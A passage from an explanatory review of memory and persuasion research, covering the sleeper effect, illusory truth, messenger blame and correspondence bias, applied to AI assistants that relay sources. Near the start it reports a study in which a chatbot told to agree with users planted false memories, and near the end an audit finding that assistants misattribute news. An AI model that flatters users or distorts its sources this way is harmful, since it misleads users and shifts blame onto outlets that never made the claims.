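| Generative chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 |

The paper describes the 36.4 per cent as a share of users, but according to its own statistics, the figure is an average of 1.82 false details out of five.

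The chat format on its own seems to have had little effect, since the scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ reliably. The generative chatbot's replies made the difference. Because the researchers had told it to agree, the result shows what a flattering interviewer can do, not how often an ordinary assistant distorts a memory. Chan and colleagues didn't include a human interviewer who behaved the same way, but they mention earlier research in which a social robot that gave people wrong information influenced their memory about as much as a person did.

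On the first day, the generative chatbot's group accepted more than three times as many false details as the control group, but a week later it accepted fewer than twice as many. The gap narrowed because the control group had acquired more false memories, possibly because the first test had introduced them to the same details. The chatbot group's false memories hadn't faded, and after a week that group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

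Tom's situation is closer to the experiment in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), because the original there was a text. In the experiment, 180 people read an article and were split into five groups. Four groups either read a summary of the article or discussed it with a chatbot, and the summary or chatbot was either honest or misleading. The fifth group did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more of them than the misleading summary.

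Without the honest versions, any extra errors in the chatbot group might have come from the conversation itself instead of the false information. It's less clear why a conversation should cause more errors than a summary. Unlike readers of a summary, people in a discussion have to respond, and if they elaborate on a false detail, they give it the same traces of effort that led Perfect and Stark's students to claim other people's ideas. The chatbot may also have repeated its false details more often, which would be enough to explain the difference.

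Someone who remembers that the police chatbot mentioned a car might still report a car because they assume the police know what happened. These errors therefore don't necessarily show that people mistook the assistant's addition for part of the original. To separate trust in the chatbot from confusion about the source, researchers would have to ask whether each detail came from the original, the chatbot, both or neither.

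Participants in both experiments had also seen the original before the chatbot misled them, so an accurate memory of it could have protected them. Tom never opened the Courier's article, so he has no memory of it to compare with the coffee advice. A colleague who had read the article might notice that it never mentioned coffee, if she asked the assistant about it soon enough after reading.

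## What happens to belief when the source is forgotten

People often believe or doubt a claim because of who made it. If they remember the claim but forget its source, they may keep a belief after the reason for it is gone, or drop a doubt that was well founded.

Suppose Tom asks the assistant whether he would sleep better in a nap pod, a reclining seat with a hood, than on the sofa in the porters' room. The assistant finds a page by a company that sells the pods. It tells him that a pod shuts out light and noise, so people fall asleep sooner, and that drivers who nap in one have half as many near misses. It adds that these figures come from the manufacturer and that nobody has checked them. Tom dismisses the claim. A month later, when the hospital asks staff how to spend some money, he remembers that pods halve near misses but not that the claim came from the manufacturer.

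Does he now believe the claim more than he did at first? Psychologists have studied versions of this question since the 1940s.

### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after the soldiers watched an army propaganda film. As Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) recount in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, the gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was wider after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's group called this the sleeper effect. The term now means a rise over time in the influence of a message that people first discounted because of its source or a warning.

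The group's first explanation was that people forget an unreliable source but remember its arguments. Hovland and Weiss tested this in 1951 with articles on four topics, including antihistamines and atomic submarines, which they attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Four weeks later, the articles from trustworthy sources had lost influence, while those from untrustworthy sources had kept theirs or gained a little. But readers could still name the untrustworthy sources when asked. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people dissociate the message from its source, so they can still recall the source but no longer think of it when the topic comes up.

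In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, the credibility of a message's source made almost no difference to people's opinions three weeks after they received it, unless the researchers reminded them of the source just before asking. With the reminder, credibility mattered at least as much as it had at the start.

Tom might likewise name the manufacturer correctly if asked where the claim came from, but not think about it when he fills in the hospital's form. He would pass a test of source memory even though the source had stopped affecting what he believed.

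### A rise in belief or a narrower gap

Researchers distinguish an absolute sleeper effect from a relative one. In an absolute effect, people who had a reason to discount a message become more persuaded by it over time, and their opinions move further than those of people who never saw it. In a relative effect, the gap in persuasion between messages from credible and non-credible sources narrows. This can happen without anyone becoming more persuaded, if people who trusted their source become less convinced.

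Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports, with an average delay of 18 days before the first follow-up. They used standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, to measure changes.

| What people received | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| A message with a credible source | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to discount it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

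People who had discounted the message came to agree with it slightly more, but so did people who had never seen it, so on average there was no absolute sleeper effect. There was a relative one, because the gap in agreement between people who had trusted their source and people who had discounted the message narrowed. Nearly three-quarters of that narrowing came from people who had trusted their source becoming less persuaded.

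A rise in agreement can also be misleading if the message backfired at first, because people who reacted against a disliked speaker may only be drifting back to their old opinion. Kumkale and Albarracín found no sign of this. Immediately after the message, people with a reason to discount it still agreed with it somewhat more than people who hadn't seen it. The typical warning weakened the message without cancelling its effect, which suggests that Tom may have believed a little of the manufacturer's claim from the start.

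### When belief does rise

Results varied widely between experiments around these averages. Belief rose more when both the message and the reason to discount it had a strong initial impact. Weak arguments don't persuade people even without a reason to discount them, and when that reason is weak, the message persuades people immediately, leaving little room for belief to rise later.

In experiments by Gruder and colleagues in 1978, agreement with a message later rose most when a disclaimer had strongly suppressed the message's initial effect. A disclaimer eliminated the initial effect of a message about a four-day working week, and agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. Another message, about left turns at red lights, remained somewhat persuasive despite its disclaimer, and agreement with it did not rise. A second experiment tested five versions of the disclaimer. Agreement rose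 by about 0.4 standard deviations after the two that had suppressed the message most, and by less than 0.2 after the two that had suppressed it least. At the follow-up, no more than 6 per cent of people in any of the five groups remembered the disclaimer.

Chance may account for part of this pattern. If a group's first average happens to be low, the warning will seem to have worked well, and the group's next average will probably be higher whatever its members remember. Across the literature, groups given a reason to discount the message averaged only 27 people, so chance could matter a good deal.

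The order of message and warning also matters. In 17 experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues mostly found a sleeper effect when the warning came after the message, and not when it came first. In the last experiment, agreement rose by 0.23 to 0.30 when the warning came second and fell by 0.08 when it came first. They argued that the message and the warning act like two opposing messages, and that the influence of whichever comes second fades faster. Another possibility is that readers told beforehand that a source is unreliable don't bother to take in its arguments, so they have little to remember later.

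The rise was also larger among people who were able or motivated to think about the message. Tom meets several of these conditions. The arguments for the pod are sensible, he has a practical reason to consider them, and the caveat came last. However, the messages in these experiments averaged 510 words, and in 60 per cent of the data sets people received them more than once. A few sentences in a chat may not persuade people strongly enough to produce a large rise later.

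### How much a source's credibility matters

Forgetting the source of a claim would hardly matter if the source had barely affected belief. In *The Effects of Source Credibility*, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) estimated the source's effect from 53 data sets in which a message came from either a credible or a non-credible source. Many of the same experiments appear in the sleeper effect review, so the two analyses are not independent evidence.

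Right after the message, people agreed more with the credible source, but the difference was smaller about two weeks later. It fell from 0.35 to 0.21 standard deviations in a fixed-effects analysis, which assumes that every experiment estimates the same true effect. In a random-effects analysis, which lets the true effect vary between experiments, it fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

These effects are modest. If the source made no difference, there would be a 50 per cent chance that a randomly chosen reader of the credible version agreed with the message more than a randomly chosen reader of the other version. Assuming answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.35 raises that chance to about 60 per cent, and an effect of 0.21 raises it to about 56 per cent.

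The source mattered far more to some readers than to others.

| Readers | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Kumkale and colleagues explain that people rely on a source's credibility when they have nothing better to go on. A prior opinion or knowledge of the subject gives them something else to use. Repeating the message also reduced the effect among people without a prior opinion, from 0.78 to 0.53, presumably because they had a second chance to judge the arguments. Because most of the experiments were decades old, the researchers inferred from the topic whether people would have an opinion or know much, so they may have put some readers in the wrong row.

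The source's influence in particular seems to fade. When people read a message with no information about its source, their agreement fell by only 0.07 over the same kind of delay, but the effect of credibility fell by 0.51 among people who had no prior opinion and saw the message once.

Many questions to an assistant come from people in this position. Tom has no opinion about nap pods, knows little about them and reads the answer once. Whether he judges the credibility of the assistant or of the manufacturer, that judgment should affect him strongly at first and much less later.

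Among readers without a prior opinion, the effect of credibility stayed level when the topic was relevant to them, at 0.73 in the first measurement and 0.76 in the second. This may mean that people hold on to sources for topics that affect them personally, but the result comes from two data sets in a single experiment, which took both measurements on the same day.

### Advertisements and independent tests

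In experiments with labelled claims, the influence of the source faded within minutes. In the first of two experiments reported in *Source memory for advertisements*, 122 students read 80 claims about invented brands, such as that a snack contained only organic ingredients. A label above each claim said either "Advertisement" or "Foundation for Brand Testing", which the researchers had described as a renowned independent institute. Half of the claims were plausible and half were implausible, and the researchers assigned the labels at random. The students rated each claim from −3 (highly non-credible) to +3 (highly credible). After about ten minutes of memorising digits, they rated the claims again without the labels.

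| Claim and label | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible, independent testing | 1.37 | 0.91 |
| Plausible, advertisement | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Implausible, independent testing | −1.13 | −1.46 |
| Implausible, advertisement | −1.56 | −1.65 |

Plausible claims labeled as independently tested were at first rated 0.71 points more credible than those labeled as advertisements, but only 0.27 points more credible at the second rating. For implausible claims, the gap shrank from 0.43 to 0.19. Both gaps narrowed because the independently tested claims lost credibility, not because the advertisements gained any.

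The second experiment, with 111 students, suggests why. Students rated claims with no label about the same as claims labeled "Advertisement", apparently because they distrusted any product claim that an independent institute had not backed. Since the "Advertisement" label had not lowered their belief, forgetting it could not bring belief back up. The "Foundation for Brand Testing" label had raised belief, but most of that increase disappeared. For plausible claims, its advantage over the advertisement label shrank from 0.49 points to 0.09.

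Students recognised most of the claims but seldom remembered their labels. The researchers estimated that the probability of remembering a recognised claim's label ranged from 0.02 to 0.37 in the first experiment and from 0.08 to 0.24 in the second. This fits the idea that the labels lost influence because students forgot them, but the researchers didn't test whether ratings differed between claims whose labels students remembered and claims whose labels they had forgotten.

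*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Law in which people read short marketing claims, supposedly from a trustworthy source such as a consumer report or an untrustworthy one such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, they judged the claims from the trustworthy source to be truer, but only if they still remembered the source. This can't prove that forgetting the source removed the difference, because people who read more closely might both remember more sources and take them more seriously.

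Law also found that when people had forgotten the source, they rated claims from untrustworthy sources as truer than claims they had never seen. Simply having seen a claim before seemed to make it more believable.

### Repetition and perceived truth

People rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the usual experiment, people read trivia statements that few of them could check from memory, and later rate the truth of some of these mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects.

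The leading explanation is that people take the ease of reading a repeated statement, known as fluency, as a sign of truth, much as they can take that ease as a clue to the source. Another explanation is that repetition strengthens the links between the ideas in a statement, so the statement fits together better in memory.

Source forgetting is another possible explanation for the illusory truth effect. Tom might find the claim about nap pods familiar, forget that he has seen it only once, in a chat, and assume that he has heard it from several places. He would then treat one manufacturer's claim as common knowledge. If source forgetting were the main cause of the effect, the effect should grow as people forget where they saw a statement. Explanations based on fluency or familiarity predict that it will shrink, because both fade over time.

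Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested the effect of delay in *The Trajectory of Truth*. Their 567 participants sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, then rated the truth of different sets of repeated and new statements immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated repeated statements higher than new ones by 0.68 points immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of new statements hardly changed.

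This decline counts against source forgetting as the main explanation, but forgetting the source might still increase belief while fading familiarity reduces it by more. Henderson and colleagues did not design the study to separate the mechanisms, and earlier experiments had conflicting results about delay. One found no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week.

The trivia statements also had no publisher or speaker. The only source that participants could forget was the first part of the experiment, which gave them no particular reason to doubt a statement. The study therefore can't show what happens when people forget that a claim came from someone they distrusted.

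Repetition can raise belief even when people know the source. Nadarevic and colleagues showed people new and previously seen claims from credible and non-credible sources. Credibility and repetition each raised perceived truth, and their effects were additive, so repetition made claims more believable whether or not the source was credible. Remembering that a source is not credible can offset the effect of repetition, but that offset is lost when people forget the source.

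Ye and colleagues conclude that the effect of repeating a statement depends heavily on people's first encounter with it: what they did when they first read it, how long they saw it, and whether anything indicated that it was true or false. Drawing on earlier studies, they add that labelling a source as unreliable may help only if people recall the label when they judge the claim.

### An assistant's caveat about a weak source

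These findings suggest that Tom's belief in the nap pod probably won't rise much on its own, since the average absolute sleeper effect is zero. But if he asks about pods again, or a colleague repeats the manufacturer's figure, the repetition will probably make the claim somewhat more credible to him, and he may no longer think of the caveat.

A more likely harm is that the caveat stops separating weak claims from strong ones. When Tom first read both answers, he had good reason to believe Hellström's finding about lane drifting more than the manufacturer's figure about near misses. If he forgets both sources, he may become less sure of Hellström's finding while his opinion of the pod stays the same, and the two claims would then seem about equally believable.

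A caveat about a source's credibility may work only if readers see it before the source's statement. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) studied why people keep relying on information after it has been retracted. They gave 435 people a fictitious news report containing a claim and a retraction, each from either a journalist or a low-credibility blogger. Some participants learned how credible each source was just before reading its statement, and others just after. The source's credibility affected how much people later relied on the claim only if they learned about it beforehand.

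This seems to conflict with the sleeper effect experiments, in which a warning after the message could cancel the message's effect. The kind of warning may explain the difference. Gruder told readers outright that the conclusion was false, whereas Hey and colleagues only revealed who had made each statement. The assistant's caveat falls between these, since the assistant says that nobody has checked the figures but doesn't call them wrong. On either set of results, a caveat at the end offers weak protection, because it may not lower belief at all or may lower it only for a while, much as *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports for warnings on fake news.

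People who forget where a claim came from can also misattribute it to the assistant that relayed it. Participants in the classic experiments could forget the source too, but they usually had no other plausible source to put in its place. Tom could forget that the claim came from the manufacturer and still remember that he read about the pod in a chat. If he trusts the assistant, he may then believe the claim because he thinks the assistant vouched for it. His belief could rise above its original level, even if forgetting the manufacturer would not have raised it on its own.

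The experiments on the sleeper effect, product labels and repetition did not use AI assistants. Other studies have tested separate steps of the process with AI. König and colleagues tested whether readers notice that ChatGPT wrote a text, Metzger and colleagues tested whether they remember that a claim came from an AI-written website, and Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's false details persist. But none of these studies attached a caveat about an outside source to a relayed claim and then tracked people's belief in the claim.

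An experiment could test for a sleeper effect by having an assistant relay a manufacturer's claim with a caveat before it, with the caveat after it, or with no caveat, while a fourth group sees no claim. Researchers would measure belief in the claim immediately for some people in each group and a month later for others, then ask who had made the claim. A rise in belief in the group that saw the caveat last would be an absolute sleeper effect only if it exceeded any rise in the group that saw no claim. If the rise occurred mainly among people who named the assistant as the source, that would suggest they had transferred their trust in the assistant to the claim.

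## Who gets credit and blame for relayed content

Someone who knows where a message came from can still hold it against whoever delivered it. Tom might remember that a diagnosis came from a sleep clinic but like the assistant less for telling him. In Goffman's terms, he would know that the assistant was only the animator but respond to it partly as if it were the principal.

Psychologists have found that people dislike those who bring bad news, associate speakers with the traits they describe in others, and assume that a writer believes an essay even when somebody else chose its position. Nobody appears to have tested any of these effects with a chatbot that relays another source's words, though one experiment repeated the essay study with a robot.

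### Bringing bad news

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on people who deliver bad news they did not cause. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did, although the colleague had no influence over the draw. This comparison alone can't separate dislike after bad news from extra warmth after good news.

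In another experiment, participants imagined learning whether a skin biopsy had found cancer. One nurse gave the result and a second was there to schedule a follow-up appointment. Bad news lowered participants' ratings of the first nurse but not the second, so being present wasn't enough to make a nurse disliked. John and colleagues also found that the effect is distinct from how people react to information they disagree with.

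They explain the dislike partly as an attempt to make sense of chance events. People want a reason for what happened to them, and the messenger is the nearest person who might supply one. In line with this, participants who imagined a three-hour flight delay rated the employee who announced it especially low if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot, which made the delay seem less fair.

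People may even imagine that the messenger wanted the bad outcome. Some participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to think the researcher who told them so had been hoping they would lose. This was only a correlation, so John and colleagues then varied what participants knew about the messenger's motives. Participants disliked a messenger with bad news less when they knew the messenger meant well.

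Suppose Tom pastes a letter from a sleep clinic into a chat and asks what it means. The assistant explains that the clinic has diagnosed sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and has told him not to drive until he starts treatment. If the assistant were a person, Tom would probably like it less than if the letter had given him the all-clear, particularly if he wasn't expecting the diagnosis, even though he would know the clinic had made it. That dislike could do harm if the assistant went on to explain the treatment, because, as Warren notes, people are reluctant to take advice from those they dislike.

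However, if the dislike depends on suspecting a motive, an assistant may attract less of it than a nurse would. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found that when an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if an AI agent had made it than if a human had. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a human. *Bad News?* attributes both results to people perceiving weaker intentions in AI agents. By the same reasoning, Tom wouldn't suspect the assistant of hoping he was ill, and he might not feel especially grateful to it for telling him he was well.

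The agents in that research made offers rather than relaying a decision that participants knew somebody else had made, so the results bear only indirectly on Tom's case. Tom might also suspect the company behind the assistant, since some of the people Jonas and colleagues interviewed thought about a chatbot's developers when judging whether to trust it. If the assistant recommended a particular breathing machine after relaying the diagnosis, profit would be an obvious motive for him to suspect.

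### Describing someone else

If Mary says her friend John returned a lost wallet with all the money in it, listeners tend to think John is honest. They also come to associate honesty with Mary, even though she has said nothing about herself. Psychologists call this spontaneous trait transference. It also happens with unflattering traits, so someone who keeps describing other people's dishonesty may come to seem dishonest.

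Skowronski and colleagues reported four studies of the effect in 1998. They found that the association between a speaker and the trait persisted over time and influenced people's impressions of the speaker. It arose even when people had no logical reason to draw a conclusion about the speaker, and it also appeared with more naturalistic material. The researchers concluded that people were associating the trait with the speaker mindlessly rather than reasoning about what kind of person would say such a thing.

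An experiment by Brown and Bassili in 2002 supports this explanation. They replaced the speakers' faces with pictures of objects, such as a banana, and found that participants associated the traits with the objects too. Since objects don't choose what to talk about, participants could not have inferred the traits from that choice.

Trait transference is not a form of source misattribution. *Interfering with inferential, but not associative, processes underlying spontaneous trait inference* found that it is not caused by people mistaking someone who is describing another person for someone describing themselves. A listener who hears Mary say that John returned a wallet could associate Mary with honesty and still know that John was the one who returned it.

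Suppose Tom asks the assistant to summarise a discussion on the hospital's staff forum, and it reports that a nurse called the night manager lazy. If the effect extends to assistants, Tom might associate laziness with the assistant, even if it clearly attributed the remark to the nurse.

*Spontaneous trait inference and transference* (Ramos, Garcia-Marques and Hamilton, 2018) gives some reason to doubt that this would happen in a text window. In the study, 52 students read twelve sentences that each began with a person's name, without a picture. In half of the sentences the named person did something, such as visiting a sick friend in hospital, and in the other half they described what a friend had done. After four minutes of anagrams, the students saw each name beside a trait word, such as "friendly", and said whether that word had been in that person's sentence.

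Most of the sentences only implied the trait. If students had linked it to the named person, they should have falsely remembered the trait word more often beside that person's name than beside someone else's. This happened for people who had done something themselves (52 per cent against 35 per cent). For people who had only described a friend, the figures were 37 and 45 per cent, the reverse of the expected pattern, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

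Ramos and colleagues conclude that trait transference depends on seeing the speaker. But their experiment had no comparison group that saw faces. Each student also made only two matched and two mismatched judgements about speakers who had described a friend, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

Most assistants appear as a name and a small logo beside a block of text. These results suggest that users wouldn't associate the name alone with the traits of the people the assistant describes. The banana result suggests that they might do so with a picture, in which case an assistant with an animated face would be at greater risk. An assistant also describes many people to each user, some kind and some cruel, and the associations might interfere with one another. Even if one association lasted, it isn't clear what it would mean for a user to see an assistant as lazy.

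An insult aimed at the user is different because it is bad news for them. If Tom asks what people on the forum say about him and the answer is unflattering, he may dislike the assistant for delivering it.

### Opinions written to order

When an assistant relays an opinion, users may assume that the assistant shares it. The classic evidence for this kind of assumption comes from *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967). In the first experiment, 51 students read a short exam answer that either defended or criticised Fidel Castro's Cuba. The writer had either been free to choose a side or been assigned one. The students estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

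Students gave the defenders an average score of 44.1 and the critics 22.9, even though the question had determined which side each essay took. If students had disregarded these essays, they would have given both groups the same score.

Two more experiments produced the same pattern. In one, 97 students judged the author of an opening statement for a college debate. In the other, 121 students listened to a recorded speech about racial segregation. The speaker was a student from either New Jersey or Georgia who had received a list of arguments written by other people. The table shows how far apart, in points, the students placed speakers who argued for opposite sides. The Castro scale spanned 60 points and the segregation scale 90.

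| Topic and speaker | Gap when the speaker chose a side | Gap when the speaker had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 42.2 | 21.2 |
| Castro, debate statement | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Segregation, northern speaker | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| Segregation, southern speaker | 51.9 | 25.3 |

Learning that the speaker had no choice roughly halved the gap each time. Inattention doesn't explain the remaining gap, because students in the debate experiment who read a pro-Castro statement written to order rated its author's freedom of choice at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some students had just written a speech to order themselves, but this made no systematic difference to their judgements.

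Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias, but they disagree about whether it is really a mistake. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, argues that an essay written to order can still be evidence of what its writer thinks. Jennings's model places attitudes on a line from negative (against) to positive (in favour). If *a* is the writer's own attitude, *p* is the position the writer has to argue for, and *s* is the strength of the pressure, from 0 to 1, the writer will on average produce an essay at this position:

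expected position = a(1 − s) + ps

Suppose that a teacher asks for an essay at position 2 and that the pressure is 0.5. A writer who already holds that position will write an essay at 2. An opponent whose attitude is −2 will compromise and write a neutral essay, at 0. A reader who sees a wholehearted essay at 2 therefore has some reason to think the writer agrees with it. The reader should also consider how common each attitude is, so the probability of an attitude given the essay is

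p(a | e, p, s) ∝ p(a) × p(e | a, p, s)

where *e* is the position of the essay. The essay gives no information about the writer only if the pressure would make supporters and opponents write the same thing, which in this model means that *s* is 1. The teacher must also have assigned sides without regard to what the writers thought.

Jennings compared the model with the judgements of 127 students. The students placed writers of opposing essays 1.71 points apart, and the model produced the same gap when *s* was 0.75. Jennings tried several values of *s* and reported the one that fitted, which makes the match less impressive. Judgements can also be consistent with people's assumptions when the assumptions are wrong. In earlier research that Jennings cites, participants judged essays that other participants really had written to order, and their estimates of the writers' views were closer to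 the essays than to what the writers said they believed.

Applied to an assistant, the model shows that the user's question matters. Suppose the Courier publishes a column arguing that hospitals should abolish twelve-hour night shifts, and Tom asks an assistant what the column argues. The column determines what a faithful answer contains. The pressure is close to 1, so he can learn almost nothing about the assistant's own leanings from the answer. Jones and Harris likewise expected the effect to disappear if a speaker merely read out a speech someone else had supplied, though their experiments didn't test this. The nearest equivalent in a chat is a direct quotation.

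If Tom instead asks whether hospitals should abolish twelve-hour shifts, and the assistant replies with the columnist's argument, it has selected one opinion from many. Tom would have some reason to think the assistant leans that way, even though the opinion is the columnist's. If the assistant paraphrases the argument, it also chooses how strongly to put it.

Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, came closest to testing a machine. They analysed responses from 231 American adults, all of whom supported legal medical marijuana. Each participant watched a one-minute speech for or against legalisation, given by either a graduate student or Pepper, a humanoid robot. They told some participants that the speaker had chosen which side to argue and others that the side had been assigned. Participants rated what they thought the speaker truly believed,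 from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

| Speaker with no choice of side | Spoke in favour | Spoke against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

The gap was more than twice as large for the robot, mainly because participants took its unpopular speech literally. When the robot had supposedly chosen its side, the gap was 3.29, so telling people that it had no choice made almost no difference. Participants were also more confident about the robot's beliefs than about the human's.

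Participants may have meant something different by a robot's belief than by a person's. Edwards and Edwards suggest that people who see a robot as a programmed machine may think its attitude is just its behaviour. On that view, a robot has no private opinion that its speech could misrepresent. This remains a guess because nobody asked participants what they meant.

When a robot argued the unpopular side, people did rate it more favorably overall if it hadn't chosen that side (4.71 out of 7) than if it had (3.91). Having a choice made no reliable difference to ratings of the human speaker. A user might similarly say that an assistant supports the columnist's proposal without thinking less of the assistant. That may also be why AI agents can seem to have strong attitudes in this experiment and weak intentions in Garvey's.

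The robot is an imperfect comparison for an assistant relaying a column, because participants were told that the robot had written its own speech. They therefore had no outside author to credit with the opinion. An assistant that writes "the columnist argues" names one, which should weaken the effect.

Wider experience of an assistant might weaken it too. *Confusing Context with Character* describes an experiment where people played one of two games for real money, one that encouraged cooperation and one that encouraged selfishness. They expected a partner from the cooperative game to be more generous in a later task, and would pay for the chance to receive that partner's gift, even though the games had been assigned at random. Playing both games reduced this mistake, and learning how each player had behaved in both eliminated it. If Tom had also seen the assistant summarise an opposing column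 just as faithfully, he might be less inclined to think the assistant agreed with either column.

Researchers would have to ask two separate questions to distinguish mistakes about origin from mistakes about endorsement: "Whose opinion is this?" and "What does the assistant itself think?" Someone who names the columnist and says that the assistant agrees has identified the origin correctly, but may be wrong about whether the assistant agrees.

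### Errors in AI news summaries

People can also blame the source an assistant names for the assistant's errors. In 2025 the BBC published a survey of 2,000 people in the UK about errors in AI-generated news. Ponsford (2025) reports in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* that the BBC concluded people don't blame only the assistant for such errors.

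In the survey, 35 per cent of adults instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. When asked who should ensure accuracy, 36 per cent said AI providers, 31 per cent said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules, and 23 per cent said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name. The EBU and BBC also report that 42 per cent would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

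A substantial minority, from 23 to 42 per cent depending on the question, thus gave answers that count against the outlet. People may say a news provider should carry responsibility for an error without thinking it caused the error, and they may trust an outlet less without thinking it did anything wrong. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, people in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible.

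Whom readers blame may also depend on the kind of error, though these figures don't separate errors by kind. Readers might blame the tool for a wrong date because it looks like a technical slip. If the summary distorts the meaning, they might instead blame the outlet it named, since the distortion looks more like the slant people already associate with newspapers and broadcasters.

These answers don't show whom people would remember as the origin of a claim. People can also hold an outlet responsible without believing that it wrote the faulty words. Someone might think that the Courier should monitor how assistants use its name, or should stop them from using its articles, while knowing that an assistant made the mistake. The questions made the source of the mistake clear, because they were about errors in AI-generated summaries.

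Real users often don't have that information. When Tom reads the advice to drink coffee before his nap, followed by a link to the Courier, he sees no sign that the assistant added the advice. If he later hears that it is bad, he may blame the Courier because he believes the Courier printed it. That would be a source misattribution, and researchers can't detect it with a survey that begins by telling respondents the AI made an error.

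People who trust an assistant to summarise accurately are particularly likely to blame the source for the assistant's errors. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise accurately. If such a reader finds an error in a summary, the obvious conclusion is that the original article was wrong. The outlet that takes the blame may never have made the claim. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 per cent of the news answers audited.

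## Predicting when the assistant will be credited

Suppose the assistant also tells Tom that, according to the Courier, 31 of 40 hospitals have nowhere for night staff to lie down. The Courier's reporters rang the hospitals themselves, so the newspaper is the original source. A week later, a researcher asks Tom who originally made the claim. Tom will wrongly answer "the assistant" only if he doesn't remember that the Courier was the source and then picks the assistant over himself, another source or "I don't know".

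A short formula combines these steps. It is an original illustration rather than a published model, and nobody has fitted it to data.

P(assistant credited) = (1 − nr)g

The term n is the chance that a user notices the original source, and r is the chance that a user who noticed it still remembers it when asked. The chance that a user remembers the source is therefore nr. The last term, g, is the chance that a user who doesn't remember the source names the assistant.

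In an invented example, half of users notice the Courier (n = 0.5), 40 per cent of those remember it a week later (r = 0.4), and 60 per cent of users without the memory name the assistant (g = 0.6). The predicted share of users who name the assistant is then (1 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.48. If every user notices the Courier, the share falls to 0.36. If n stays at 0.5 and g halves instead, it falls to 0.24.

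In this example, getting everyone to notice the source has fairly little effect because most of them forget it. If r were 0.9, raising n from 0.5 to 1 would cut the chance of crediting the assistant from 0.33 to 0.06. For Hellström's finding about naps, n is zero because the assistant never named her, so Tom's chance of crediting the assistant is g, however good his memory is.

Researchers could estimate the terms by testing one group immediately after reading and another a week later. If 50 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second named the Courier, n would be about 0.5 and r about 0.4, ignoring lucky guesses. Among those in the second group who did not name the Courier, g would be the share who named the assistant.

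### Would users name the assistant?

Existing studies provide little evidence about g. The many "I can't remember" answers in the British news survey suggest that g is low, but the survey gave readers no way to name a platform.

People tend to remember who told them something in conversation. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, participants correctly recalled 9,012 ideas and named a speaker for nearly all of them. They were right about the speaker at least 90 per cent of the time, even when they had only overheard the exchange. If Tom remembers his chat with the assistant equally well but has forgotten the Courier, the assistant will be an obvious candidate for the source of the claim.

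On the other hand, people connect a claim less firmly with someone they know is only passing it on. Mirny and Spiller showed participants statements about books beside the names and photographs of six people. They told some participants that the six had written the statements, and others that the six were retelling statements drawn from a hat. Participants later matched about 35 per cent of statements to the right author but only 27 per cent to the right reteller. Users who think of an assistant as a reteller might therefore be less inclined to name it. However, these participants had to tell six retellers apart, whereas Tom has only one assistant.

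### What the formula leaves out

Tom may remember both sources and say that the assistant told him what the Courier had reported. The formula counts this as a success, which is right if the question is about the original source. It does not cover partial memory, such as remembering only that the figure came from "some newspaper".

It also treats the three terms as independent, though they probably aren't. A user who never noticed a publisher may assume the assistant is the origin, whereas one who noticed a publisher but forgot its name may say "I don't know". Suppose g is 0.75 for the first user and 0.35 for the second. With n = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the overall chance is still 0.48, but raising n to 1 cuts it to 0.21, rather than to 0.36 as it would if the terms were independent. Displaying the source prominently could then prevent many misattributions even if most users forgot which source it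 was.

### Predictions for eight conditions

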